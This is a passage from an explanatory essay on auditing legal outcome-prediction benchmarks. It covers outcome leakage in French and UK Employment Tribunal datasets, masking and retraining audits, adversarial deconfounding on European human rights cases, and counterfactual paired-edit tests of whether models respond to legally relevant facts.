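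Only one task concerns outcomes. It uses 810 French decisions, 93 percent of them from the Cour de cassation, and the models receive the facts section with the ruling removed. The seven possible results include quashing the lower court's decision, rejecting the appeal and declaring it inadmissible. The scan scored 32 percent, the same as always giving the most common result. The models scored between 27 and 44 percent, and three of the nine fell below that baseline. Sonnet 5 scored highest, but its lead over Qwen3 235B could be due to chance.

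The scores are low partly because an account of the facts leaves out most of what the Cour de cassation is deciding. The court reviews whether the lower court applied the law correctly and does not decide the facts again. The task is still outcome categorisation, because the facts come from the decision itself. The task seems to contain fewer cues than most, but the scan is weak evidence for that.

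The reason is the language of the labels. In five of the twelve tasks, the prompts printed in the paper offer labels in the language of the documents, and the scan beat the majority baseline in all five. In the other seven, including the outcome task, the models had to answer in English, with words such as "granted" and "denied". The scan beat the baseline in only one of these, Lithuanian case types, where "civil" is the beginning of the Lithuanian word "civilinė". It scored 49 percent on that task, close to the 50 percent it would get by finding the civil cases and giving all the others the most common label.

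This pattern suggests that the scan looked for English words in foreign texts, which would explain why it found nothing. If so, some of the six tasks that Ovcharov considers free of printed labels may contain them. Dutch court type is the most suspicious, because the models scored 82 to 97 percent there while the scan found nothing. For the French outcomes, a better search would look for the standard phrases of the ruling, such as "rejette" or "casse et annule", in case some survived the removal.

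The benchmark also includes no OpenAI or Google models, and all its courts are European. Court decisions are public, so models may remember some of them. Ovcharov examined this possibility by comparing older decisions with newer ones. Ovcharov, the sole author, works in the legal-technology business. *Multi-Legal-Bench* lists LawRider Ltd as the affiliation, and the exam study lists LEX AI, a Ukrainian company that sells legal research and court-decision analysis to governments and law firms, according to Stanford CodeX's *SecondLayer / LEX AI*. It is not obvious which way this commercial interest might bias the results. Ovcharov has released the data, prompts, predictions and scoring code, so others can rerun the scan with French and Dutch words.

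## What removing the outcome phrases shows

A tribunal can announce a result in hundreds of ways, so an auditor of outcome prediction can't just mask a short list of label names, as Ovcharov did for court types and document forms. The auditor first has to identify the phrases that reveal the result. Watson and colleagues did this for British employment judgments in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, then measured how well a classifier did with only those phrases and how well it did without them. They conclude that classifiers use outcome phrases when they can, but still pick up real legal signal when the phrases are removed. The phrases clearly carry a lot of information, but the evidence for the remaining legal signal is much weaker.

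### How GPT-4 wrote the summaries

The UK Employment Tribunal decides disputes between workers and employers. The worker (the claimant) files a claim on a standard form, and the employer (the respondent) replies on another. These forms would be good input for a forecast, but researchers can't get thousands of them. Xie, Steffek and colleagues therefore built *The CLC-UKET Dataset* from a collection of 52,339 judgments. They dropped the one-page judgments, about 63 percent of the total, because many record only that a claimant withdrew or that an employer never responded, which left 19,090.

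GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, read each judgment and wrote eight items in one response, including the facts, the claims, the outcome and the reasons. The facts and claims became the input for prediction. The facts average about 80 words and the claims 34. The researchers kept 14,582 cases in which GPT-4 had found enough of both.

The prompt lists the facts and the outcome as separate items but has no instruction to keep the result out of the facts. The result can therefore influence the facts both when the judge writes the judgment and when GPT-4 summarizes it. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* warns that judges know the result when they write, and that "sentiment words" may show both models and human experts which way they lean. Sargeant and Steffek (2025), in *Benchmarking Case Outcome Prediction for the UK Employment Tribunal*, list information leakage first among the dataset's limitations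 and add that the machine summary may also leak information.

*Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek, 2024) had already tested GPT-4's extraction on 260 judgments. A legal expert found the facts accurate in 94 percent of them, and in 92 percent of the 124 that were suitable for prediction. But the expert was checking faithfulness to the judgment, and marked a summary as inaccurate if it left out the workplace events that the judge had used to justify the legal conclusion. That rule is sensible for a summary but bad for a forecast, because it gives better marks when GPT-4 selects facts based on the judge's reasoning.

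Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues also tried and failed to make GPT-4 separate what happened at work from what happened in the proceedings. In 26 of the 260 judgments, the tribunal had applied rule 21, which lets it decide a claim without hearing the employer, usually because the employer never responded. GPT-4 mentioned the rule among the facts in nine of the 26. A worker whose employer doesn't respond has a good chance of winning, so mentioning the rule helps a classifier predict the outcome, but a worker filling in the claim form can't know whether the rule will be applied.

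### Claims, labels and human experts

A worker may win on holiday pay and lose on discrimination in the same judgment, so Watson and colleagues predicted the outcome of each claim separately. Their data covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, a classifier received a machine-written summary of the case and a few words describing the claim, and answered "win", "loss" or "other". "Loss" includes claims that the worker withdrew or the tribunal struck out. "Other" covers interim results, such as permission to proceed to another hearing. Steffek (2026) reports in *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* that 39.5 percent of the claims were wins, 48.8 percent losses and 11.7 percent "other".

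A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims. For the 1,128 test claims, a legal expert read the full judgment and recorded the result. Two other legal experts predicted the outcomes using only what the classifiers received. They also had to mark any claim whose text gave away the result, for instance because the facts stated that the tribunal had struck it out. In the test set, 289 claims, about 26 percent, are marked as leaking.

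The best classifiers had a macro-F1 of up to 0.62. One was a support vector machine that used three-word phrases, and another combined a support vector machine with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Large language models scored 0.47 with no worked examples and 0.54 with a few. The two experts scored about 0.51.

These results do not show that the classifiers understood employment disputes better than the experts did. On the original dataset, which had four possible labels for each case, the experts beat every model, with a weighted F1 of 0.67 against 0.56 for the best one. They did well on wins (0.71) and losses (0.80) but got none of the 11 "other" cases right. An expert who repeated those three scores on the claims data would have a macro-F1 of (0.71 + 0.80 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.50, almost exactly what the two experts got. The classifiers had also learned from thousands of examples what the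 label "other" covers. This may explain much of the gap, but it is a guess because the claims differ considerably from the original cases.

The experts also had access to the leaked answers. If they used them whenever they saw them, they were probably right on most of the 289 leaking claims and must have scored below 0.51 on the rest.

### Finding the phrases

Watson and colleagues ran their audit on the phrase-based support vector machine, which uses 5,000 three-word phrases, or trigrams. The value of each phrase in a text comes from TF-IDF, a formula that in its simplest form is

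value = f × log(N ÷ n)

where f is how often the phrase occurs in the text, N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the phrase. A phrase that appears in nearly every summary, such as "by the respondent", gets a value close to zero, and a rarer one gets a higher value.

A language model flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases (4 percent) as explicit or implicit outcome cues. The classifier gave large weights to flagged phrases more often than to unflagged ones. "Unauthorised deduction from" counted strongly towards a win and "claimant failed to" towards a loss. For "other", flagged and unflagged phrases had similar typical weights, though very large weights were still more common among the flagged phrases.

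The rest of the study depends on whether these 200 phrases are the right ones, but the check on the list was small. Two reviewers judged 30 phrases and agreed on 22 of them (73 percent). The language model agreed with one reviewer on 67 percent and with the other on 53 percent. If the 30 phrases were an even mix of cues and ordinary phrases, chance agreement would be about 50 percent. With so few phrases, the margin of error on the 53 percent figure is about 18 percentage points either way. The check therefore can't show that the model was much worse than a human reviewer or much better than chance.

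The reviewers' disagreement is easy to understand, because three words seldom show whose decision or opinion is being reported. One summary printed with *The CLC-UKET Dataset* concerns a lift engineer whose employer dismissed him after he freed two trapped passengers without using a safety barrier. At the end of the summary, a manager "upheld the decision to dismiss" him. "Upheld the decision" looks like a tribunal's ruling, but here it describes the employer's internal appeal, which took place before the claim. Similarly, "claimant failed to" could introduce a tribunal's finding that the claimant failed to prove discrimination, or an employer's complaint that the claimant failed to wear a hard hat.

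The audit and the experts also used different definitions of a cue. The experts were instructed to mark "none" if the text did not explicitly state the outcome, and had about a minute and a half per claim. The language model's list was meant to include implicit cues too. The 839 claims counted as clean are therefore free only of explicitly stated outcomes, and they include a summary that hints at the outcome.

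### Four measurements

Watson and colleagues' experiments provide four measurements of leakage, each useful for a different question. The scores in the table are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Measurement | How to get it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leakage gap | Score the same classifier on leaking claims and on clean ones, and subtract | Leaking claims scored substantially higher for every standard classifier except one |
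| Sufficiency | Train a classifier on the flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Dependence at test time | Keep the original classifier and mask the flagged phrases in the test claims | Down from 62.27 to 60.85 |
| Recoverability | Train a new classifier without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |

A classifier scores almost as well with the 200 phrases alone as with all 5,000, and removing the 200 barely lowers the score. A possible explanation is that the rest of the text contains the same information. If so, the question is whether it has that information because it describes the dispute, or because the judge and GPT-4 wrote it with the result in mind.

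### Why the leaking claims scored higher

Leaking claims might score higher because the classifier uses the stated result, but they might also be easier for other reasons. A tribunal typically strikes out a claim after the worker has missed deadlines or ignored orders, so a summary that mentions these failures suggests a loss even if the outcome isn't stated. The macro-F1 of the two groups also isn't comparable if few of the 289 leaking claims are "other", the label that people and models find hardest.

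The best evidence that the outcome phrases caused the gap is that a classifier using single words didn't show it, scoring 0.01 lower on leaking claims than on clean ones. Watson and colleagues explain that a single word can't express most outcome cues. For example, "dismissed" is ambiguous because in this tribunal employers dismiss workers and judges dismiss claims. If leaking claims were easier to predict for some other reason, the single-word classifier should have scored higher on them too.

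This argument is good but not conclusive. With groups of 289 and 839 claims, chance can move the difference between two scores by about six points either way, so a true gap of a few points could have shown up as −0.01. Some claims may also be easier in ways that single words don't reveal, such as the difference between "did not attend" and "attend". A more convincing test would match each leaking claim with a clean one of the same type and outcome. Another would compare the two groups again using the classifier trained without the flagged phrases. If the gap closed, the phrases were responsible; otherwise, the leaking claims either are easier or still contain cues that the list missed.

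### What 200 phrases can do alone

A classifier that always predicted "loss" would have a macro-F1 of about 22, assuming the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. Using the 200 phrases raises this to 56, and using all 5,000 raises it to 62, so 4 percent of the phrases account for roughly 85 percent of the improvement. With only the 200 phrases, the classifier also scores higher than the two experts, so outscoring experts on this data is not evidence of legal ability.

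But some of that 85 percent is legitimate, since "unauthorised deduction from" can also come from the name of a type of claim. Section 13 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 has the heading "Right not to suffer unauthorised deductions".

The type of claim predicts the outcome well. The Ministry of Justice's *Employment Tribunals and EAT Statistics, 2011-12* (2012) gives how many claims of each type succeeded and how many failed. The percentages below leave out default judgments, which tribunals issue when an employer doesn't contest a claim, because most of these would be too short for the dataset.

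| Type of claim | Succeeded at a hearing | Failed at a hearing, including preliminary ones | Share that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 5,100 | 3,260 | 61% |
| Unfair dismissal | 3,900 | 6,100 | 39% |
| Race discrimination | 140 | 1,050 | 12% |

A classifier that has learned only to tell wage claims from race claims will therefore get many outcomes right legitimately. An audit that counts the name of a claim as leakage overstates how much of the score is illegitimate. The expert who labelled the test claims also sorted them into six types, such as discrimination and redundancy pay, so a baseline that uses only the type would be easy to add. Subtracting that baseline's score from the score of the 200 phrases would give a fairer measure of what the cues contribute.

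"Sufficiency" here means that a classifier can predict the label from the phrases. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) uses the word in a causal sense, for the probability that adding a feature to a text without it would change the correct label. A true outcome cue has no sufficiency in this causal sense. Inserting "judgment for claimant" into the summary of a case the worker lost doesn't change the result, because the phrase comes from the judge's decision. Changing a fact such as the employer's failure to pay three months' wages, however, could change the ruling.

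### Whether a drop of 1.42 points means reliance

Watson and colleagues take the fall in macro-F1 from 62.27 to 60.85 as evidence that the classifier relies on the flagged phrases. An equal fall in accuracy would mean 16 more mistakes in 1,128 claims. Macro-F1 is more sensitive than accuracy to the rarest label. The test set has about 130 "other" claims, and about seven of them changing from right to wrong could lower macro-F1 by 1.4 points.

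Judging whether such a drop is more than chance requires knowing how many individual answers changed, which the two totals don't show. Suppose masking turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss of 16 would be significant under McNemar's test, which uses only these 40 claims. If 58 answers got worse and 42 got better, the net loss is again 16, but a split like that happens by chance fairly often. Claims from the same judgment also share a summary, so the 1,128 claims provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would.

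The same caution applies to the retrained classifier, whose score of 61.62 is 0.77 above the masked classifier's and 0.65 below the original's. If these were differences in accuracy, they would amount to about nine and seven claims. The researchers interpret the three scores to mean that the classifier depends on cues, loses them and then recovers by learning something else. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with the three classifiers being about equally good.

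Even if the drop is real, this masking test needs a control too. The researchers could repeatedly remove 200 unflagged phrases that match the flagged ones in weight and frequency. If the score fell by about 1.4 points each time, the drop would not be specific to the outcome cues.

A small drop doesn't prove that the classifier ignores cues either, because the phrases overlap. Each word in the middle of a sentence belongs to three trigrams. For example, "failed" in "The claimant failed to establish" appears in "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". If the list includes only "claimant failed to", the classifier can still use the other two, which carry almost the same information. A linear classifier tends to spread weight across phrases that occur together, so removing one would take away only part of its evidence.

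### What the retrained classifier may have learned

The score of 61.62 shows only that the classifier doesn't need these 200 phrases. Watson and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. They argue that judgments are contaminated but usable, as long as researchers audit them and remove the cues. Steffek, one of the team, put it more bluntly on a slide at a July 2026 conference: "Shortcut learning can be remedied".

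Research on image classifiers shows why this result is weaker than it sounds. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used *remove and retrain*, a standard test of which inputs matter to a model. When the researchers replaced a random 90 percent of each image with a constant value, a classifier trained on intact images fell from 76.68 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent, but one retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53 percent. Retraining lets the classifier use the remaining pixels, which repeat much of what the missing ones contained, so the recovered accuracy does not show that the missing pixels were irrelevant.

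*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a similar result with ordinary numerical data. After retraining, removing the variables that looked most important reduced accuracy about as much as removing the less important ones, possibly because combinations of other variables could replace them. In the tribunal data, the replacements could be facts that matter in law. They could also be other traces of the outcome, which could survive in at least three places.

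The phrase list is the most obvious source of error. Besides the overlapping trigrams, the language model will have missed some cues. If only 2 percent of the 4,800 phrases it didn't flag are cues, the retrained classifier still has 96 to use, almost half as many as the audit removed. The list also includes legitimate phrases, such as the names of claims, and removing them would make the remaining signal look smaller than it is. These errors push the score in opposite directions, and an agreement check on 30 phrases is too small to show which is larger.

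Features that are uninformative individually can also reveal the outcome in combination, as *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses. "Upheld" may be equally common in won and lost cases, because managers uphold dismissals and tribunals uphold claims. "Tribunal" appears in all the summaries. However, a summary with both words in one sentence is much more likely to describe a win. A reviewer who checks a list phrase by phrase has no reason to flag either word, but a transformer can use the pair because it processes the whole sentence.

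The hardest traces of the outcome to remove are in the choice of facts. In another example from *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, a business adviser won his claim for a redundancy payment. The summary states that he was 70, had worked for eight "complete years" and earned £496 a week. Redundancy pay in Britain depends on age, complete years of service and weekly pay, so the tribunal needed all three figures to award the money. A tribunal that rejected the claim, for example because he was not an employee, could have left some of them out. The summary contains no phrase that an auditor would delete.

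The adviser knew his age and pay when he applied, so both facts would pass the test of having been available before the decision. The outcome leaks through their presence in the judgment. Workers who go on to lose would put the same details on their claim forms, but a judge may leave them out of a judgment that doesn't need them. Masking words can't remove this kind of cue without also removing the facts, which would leave a classifier little to learn from.

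The score after masking is therefore closer to an upper limit on the legal signal than to an estimate of it. How far the true value falls below that limit is unknown. It is probably not zero, since the type of claim alone is informative and a summary of a dispute very likely contains something relevant to the outcome.

In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) used the summaries of 13,937 of the tribunal cases and gave their model the judge's identity along with the facts and claims. It reached a macro-F1 of 65.21 with the original four labels, the best so far on this benchmark and 5.1 points above their strongest fine-tuned text generator. The better design could be making better use of the facts, or picking up faint traces of the result that weaker models miss. Running the same audit on both systems would show whether the advantage remains without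 the flagged phrases.

### Results that would tell the two apart

Deleting more phrases can't show whether the score comes from real legal signal or from hindsight spread throughout the text, because either would keep the score stable. Telling them apart requires the claim and response forms for the same cases. If a classifier trained and tested on the forms also scored around 60, the signal would be real. If it did no better than the baseline that uses only the type of claim, most of what remained after masking must have come from the way the judge and GPT-4 wrote about the case. Watson and colleagues say these forms are largely inaccessible to researchers.

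Some cheaper experiments could narrow the range in the meantime:

- Researchers could mask every sentence that contains a flagged phrase, instead of the phrase alone. A large further drop would suggest that neighbouring words were still giving the result away, although the deleted sentences would include some legitimate facts, so the control with randomly chosen sentences matters here too.
- GPT-4 could write a second set of summaries from judgments whose reasoning and ruling the researchers had cut out. A lower score on the new summaries would indicate that part of the hindsight came from GPT-4. The judge's own choice of facts would remain in both versions.
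- Lawyers could mark implicit cues in the 839 clean claims, including telling choices of fact. If the retrained classifier did much better on the claims they marked than on similar claims they didn't, it would probably still be using the judge's hindsight.

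## Whether the model responds to the facts that matter in law

Even with no trace of the ruling in its input, a classifier can predict an outcome correctly without using the facts that decided the case, because some types of complaint usually succeed. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports success rates in the training data of LexGLUE, a collection of legal benchmarks. Complaints under Article 6, on fair trials, succeeded in 85 percent of cases, and complaints under Article 14, on discrimination, in 31 percent. A classifier that recognises a dispute about slow court proceedings and answers "Article 6 violated" will therefore usually be right.

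The weakness shows up when a classifier has to identify unsuccessful complaints. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* reports that, on another set of cases from the same court, a BERT-based classifier had an F1 of 75 out of 100 on the articles that the Court found violated, but only 10 on the articles that applicants had invoked without success. Random guessing got 11. Masking outcome phrases wouldn't reveal this problem, because the classifier doesn't need those phrases. The evaluator needs positive evidence that the classifier's answers depend on legally relevant facts.

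### Predictive words that a lawyer rejected

Santosh and colleagues tried to steer classifiers towards those facts by removing distractions. They started with the 2019 dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues, where the task is to predict whether the Court found any violation. In its training set, the word "represented" appears in 68 percent of the "no violation" cases and 17 percent of the "violation" cases. Most of the "no violation" cases were inadmissible applications, and the facts in those decisions open with a stock sentence naming the applicant and the lawyer. A judgment puts this information in the procedure section, which the dataset leaves out.

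In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) later recounted the labels and found that only 652 of the 3,549 "no violation" cases in the training set were true non-violations. A classifier trained on this data mostly learns to distinguish inadmissibility decisions from judgments.

Santosh and colleagues looked for other distractions by training small decision trees, which predict the outcome through a short series of questions about the words in the text. After training each tree, they removed the words it had used and trained another. One of the researchers, a specialist in the Court's law, then sorted these words into relevant and spurious ones. She counted a word as relevant if a lawyer could use it, on its own, in legal reasoning.

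This takes far less of an expert's time than marking up whole cases, but words are hard to judge in isolation. The words labelled spurious for predicting violated articles include "arrested" and "detained", which describe the decisive events in a case about unlawful detention. The researchers also treated the accused state and the length of the facts as distractions, since neither should sway a judge, although a forecaster may reasonably use the state's name.

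### Discouraging the model from encoding them

Deleting "represented" from the text would leave other words that carry the same information. Santosh and colleagues instead used adversarial training, which penalises a model for representing the unwanted information in any form:

1. A transformer, the feature extractor, turns the facts section into a list of numbers.
2. A classifier predicts the Court's decision from these numbers.
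3. A discriminator, a second small classifier, tries to guess the distraction from the same numbers, for instance which state stands accused.
4. Training adjusts the classifier and the discriminator so that each makes fewer mistakes.
5. Training adjusts the feature extractor so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes and the discriminator makes more.

With one discriminator each for the state, the length and the spurious words, the feature extractor minimises

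L(outcome) − λ₁L(state) − λ₂L(length) − λ₃L(words)

where each L measures the errors on one task and each λ sets how heavily a distraction counts. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and each discriminator makes this possible in a single training run. It passes the numbers forward unchanged, but multiplies the correction signal by −λ on the way back. If training succeeds, the numbers no longer help the discriminator guess the state, yet still help the classifier predict the decision. The method works only on distractions that someone has already identified.

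### Agreement with passages that an expert marked

To check whether the model now used better evidence, the researchers compared it with a lawyer, who read the facts of 50 cases from the 2019 dataset and marked the paragraphs that pointed to a violation. For the LexGLUE tasks, they used 50 cases that experts had marked for an earlier study.

To compare the model with the expert, Santosh and colleagues used feature attribution, which scores each word for its contribution to the model's answer. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly each word affects the output along the way. They combined the word scores into paragraph scores. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs, they took the model's ten highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the percentage that the expert had also marked.

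| Task | Random choice | Original model | Without paragraph numbers | With adversarial training as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given those invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

The original model chose paragraphs barely better than chance. Removing the paragraph numbers improved its choices, and adversarial training added about three or four points more, a gain that was statistically significant on the first three tasks. The predictions were about as good as before. On the first task, macro-F1 was 81.2 for the original model and 81.5 after all the changes, so the change in the model's evidence could not be seen from the outcome scores.

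The original model relied heavily on paragraph numbers. In a judgment, the facts come after the numbered procedure section, so they start at a higher number than in an inadmissibility decision. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases only, the original model's score fell from 81 to 51. A model trained without the numbers reached 83, so retraining alone would not have revealed this reliance, as was also true of the tribunal phrases.

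### How far the experts agree with each other

Even the best model shared fewer than half of its paragraphs with the expert. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often two experts would agree. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) had two human rights lawyers mark the facts of 40 cases separately for each article the applicant had invoked, giving 76 case-article pairs. The lawyers also predicted the outcome, so they weren't simply justifying one they had been given.

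Their agreement was weak. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, averaged 0.24 across the 76 pairs. The lawyers objected that the task did not specify the complaint precisely enough. Article 6, for instance, contains several separate rights, and agreement on it was only 0.15, compared with 0.26 on the other articles.

The models agreed with the two lawyers (kappas of about 0.12 and 0.09) less than the lawyers agreed with each other. Giving a model the text of the relevant article raised its micro-F1, which pools all the individual predictions, from about 66 to 74, but hardly changed its agreement with either lawyer. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models may be right for the wrong reasons. A single expert's marks are an unreliable test of this, though, because a second qualified lawyer would have marked different words.

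Namazov and colleagues instead asked a lawyer whether the highlighted passages would justify the result. Their classifier, trained on a corrected dataset, scored 0.77, and they used two methods to extract passages from ten cases. The first method learns which parts of the text it can blank out without changing the prediction. The second tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. The lawyer found the passages neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of the ten cases for the first method and nine for the second.

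Many passages were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". The first method still did best, well above randomly chosen text, on automatic tests of whether its passages reflected the classifier's behaviour. The second method did better on a remove-and-retrain test. The study is good evidence that these extracts can't serve as legal explanations, but weaker evidence about what the classifier uses, since a poor extraction method could produce the same fragments from a sensible classifier.

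### What a highlighted passage leaves open

Suppose a judgment about medical care in prison includes the sentence, "The applicant asked for a doctor in May, but the authorities failed to arrange an examination until September." A lawyer would mark this sentence, and a feature attribution method might highlight it too. This overlap doesn't show whether the model is responding to the four-month delay, which matters in law, or to the words "failed to", which may reflect the Court's view of the case.

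Scoring individual words helps a little. If "failed" gets most of the score, the evaluator has a reason to worry. But a high score for "September" doesn't prove that the model responds to the date's legal significance, because the mere presence of a date can hint at the result, as the adviser's age and pay could in the redundancy case. An evaluator can test this only by changing the text. Santosh and colleagues did this on a small scale when they inserted "represented" into the facts of a violation case and the prediction flipped.

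### Changing one thing at a time

In the paired-edit test, the evaluator changes one decisive fact, and the model's answer should change. The evaluator then goes back to the original text and changes only the evaluative wording, and the answer should stay the same. A neutral paraphrase serves as a control.

Take an invented claim for a month's wages, which the worker lost because the employer had paid.

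| Version | Text | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "The employer paid her for March on the agreed date." | Loss |
| Decisive fact changed | "The employer did not pay her for March." | Win |
| Evaluative wording added | "The employer grudgingly paid her for March on the agreed date." | Loss |
| Neutral paraphrase | "On the agreed date, she received her March wages from the employer." | Loss |

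The added wording should favour the side that lost, because a model that follows slant would still give the right answer if the wording favoured the winner. If the worker won, for example, the wording should favour the employer.

Suppose the evaluator takes 100 cases that the model predicted correctly and edits each one in this way. The numbers in the table are made up for illustration.

| | Answer stays when the wording changes | Answer changes when the wording changes | Total |
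| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer changes when the fact changes | 46 | 12 | 58 |
| Answer stays when the fact changes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

An accuracy score would count all 100 cases as successes, but the model passes both tests in only 46. In the 30 cases where neither edit changes the answer, the model may be relying on something that both edits left alone, such as the type of claim. In the 12 where only the wording edit changes the answer, it is following the slant. In the 12 where both edits change the answer, the model may be using both the facts and the wording, or almost any edit may change its answer. If neutral paraphrases changed nine answers in 100, ordinary instability would account for more than a third of the 24 changes in the right-hand column.

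A lawyer needs to check the edits and work out the new outcome, because no court has ruled on the edited case. The rest of the text must also fit the edit. If the employer now pays on time, a later paragraph about the worker's complaint over missing wages has to go as well.

The method comes from tests of general language understanding. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) uses revised versions of the premises and hypotheses in SNLI, the photo-caption dataset. A model trained on 500,000 original examples scored 90 percent on original test pairs and 54 percent on pairs with a revised premise. Adding the revised examples to the training data lowered the score of a model that saw only the hypothesis from 69 to 44 percent, because the giveaways in the hypotheses no longer matched the labels as closely. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision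 Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a group of examples close to an original one, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every member right. The model in the illustration is consistent 46 percent of the time, not counting the paraphrases.

### Legal versions of the test

A test can change facts that should matter in law or facts that shouldn't, and the second kind of change is simpler to test. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) describes changing facts that shouldn't matter in real judicial documents, one detail at a time, while keeping almost everything else the same. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) cover both kinds of change in *Which Changes Matter?*. They changed details such as intent or the amount of harm in Chinese criminal cases and checked whether the list of applicable statutes changed. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, changed its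 list about 74 percent of the time.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same model kept its list of statutes unchanged in only 6 percent of cases when irrelevant material was added. A model that changes its answer after almost any edit will look sensitive to the law if the evaluator tests only the edits that matter. The 6 percent figure probably exaggerates the model's instability, since one extra statute counts as a change and the additions were designed to mislead. It is weak evidence of how the model would react to a judge's mildly slanted prose.

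In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 matched pairs from Chinese criminal cases. Each pair has one version whose facts establish the charge and another in which a language model altered one decisive condition so that the facts don't. The researchers removed wording that gave away the outcome, and criminal-law specialists checked a sample. Language models often answered that the charge was established in both versions.

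After ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, reached a macro-F1 of 0.99 on unseen pairs. The researchers then tested it on cases from two other collections, in which they had withheld the decisive evidence or left only the accusation. It answered that the charge was established in 94 percent of these cases from one collection and 97 percent from the other, up from 85 and 63 percent before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut specific to how they built the pairs. It may have learned to look for an exonerating detail, which a bare accusation doesn't contain.

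Paired edits are therefore safer to use for testing than for training, and the test should include kinds of edits that the model hasn't trained on. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a related problem, in which the edits change only some of the relevant features. If the edits to wage claims changed only whether the employer had paid, they would not test whether the model notices that the claimant was never an employee.

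An evaluator can also keep the facts and change the legal rule. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked seven models whether a set of facts violated one article and whether the same facts violated an unrelated one, and required them to name the rule in their reasoning. Across four datasets, the models named the right rule in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. On one pair of human rights articles, swapping the articles changed the verdict in 31 to 59 percent of cases for the six smaller models. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed fewer verdicts, 14 to 23 percent for the five models that took that test, so the rule had some effect.

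The verdict doesn't always have to change, because the facts may violate neither article. In a similar test on confidentiality agreements, the right answers differed in 12 of 30 cases. A model that applied the rule correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models changed theirs in six to eight. So naming the right rule is weak evidence that a model's verdict depends on it.

### Thirty freedom-of-expression cases

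A language model can also write out its reasoning, which a lawyer can compare with the Court's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and 30 cases on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The Court published the cases in or after April 2025, which reduced the risk that the model had memorised them. The model received the facts and relevant law from each judgment, about 5,000 words on average, and had to write an assessment and predict the result.

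The Court usually asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with expression, whether the law allowed it, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt left the approach to the model, a second set out these steps, and a third had the model work them out from the Court's official guide. For 22 of the cases, three senior law students compared the answers with the Court's own assessment and rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly the model did each step.

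The model nearly always went through the four steps, even without instructions. The prompt with the expert's steps got the best average rating, 4.45, against 3.95 for the prompt without them. But the better reasoning did not improve accuracy, which was 77 percent with the expert's steps and 82 percent without them, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have been right 77 percent of the time.

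Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation between the ratings and whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08), and concluded that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. The comparison with the baseline supports this well enough, because a trivial rule that does no reasoning got the same score. The correlation is weaker support. It comes from 60 answers about only 22 cases, and most ratings were 4 or 5, so a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. The accuracy is also uncertain, since 17 correct predictions out of 22 are compatible with a true rate from about 57 to 90 percent.

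The researchers also gave the model information that a forecaster wouldn't have. Besides the Court's account of the facts, they supplied the list of precedents cited in the Court's reasoning, and a list dominated by cases that applicants won could hint at the result. The model referred to over 80 percent of the available factual paragraphs that the Court had relied on, but the drafters had already chosen which facts to include.

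The close readings are more informative than the averages. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, one answer suggested that the interference was unlawful but went on to the next step without settling the point. The Court accepted that it was lawful because the parties didn't dispute this, which was information the model didn't have. The Court then found the interference proportionate, partly because prison staff can't reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. It also distinguished printouts from officially published books, which the model failed to do. An evaluator could turn this distinction into a paired edit by replacing the printouts with a published book, asking a specialist whether the result should change, and running the model on both versions.

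## The same cases before and after the decision

A direct way to measure how much hindsight helps a classifier is to give it the same cases in two versions, one written before the ruling and one written after. Medvedeva and colleagues did this in 2021 with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used the communicated case as the early text and the facts section of the document that ended the case as the late text. On cases decided in 2019, their best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.92 with the late text and 0.64 with the early one.

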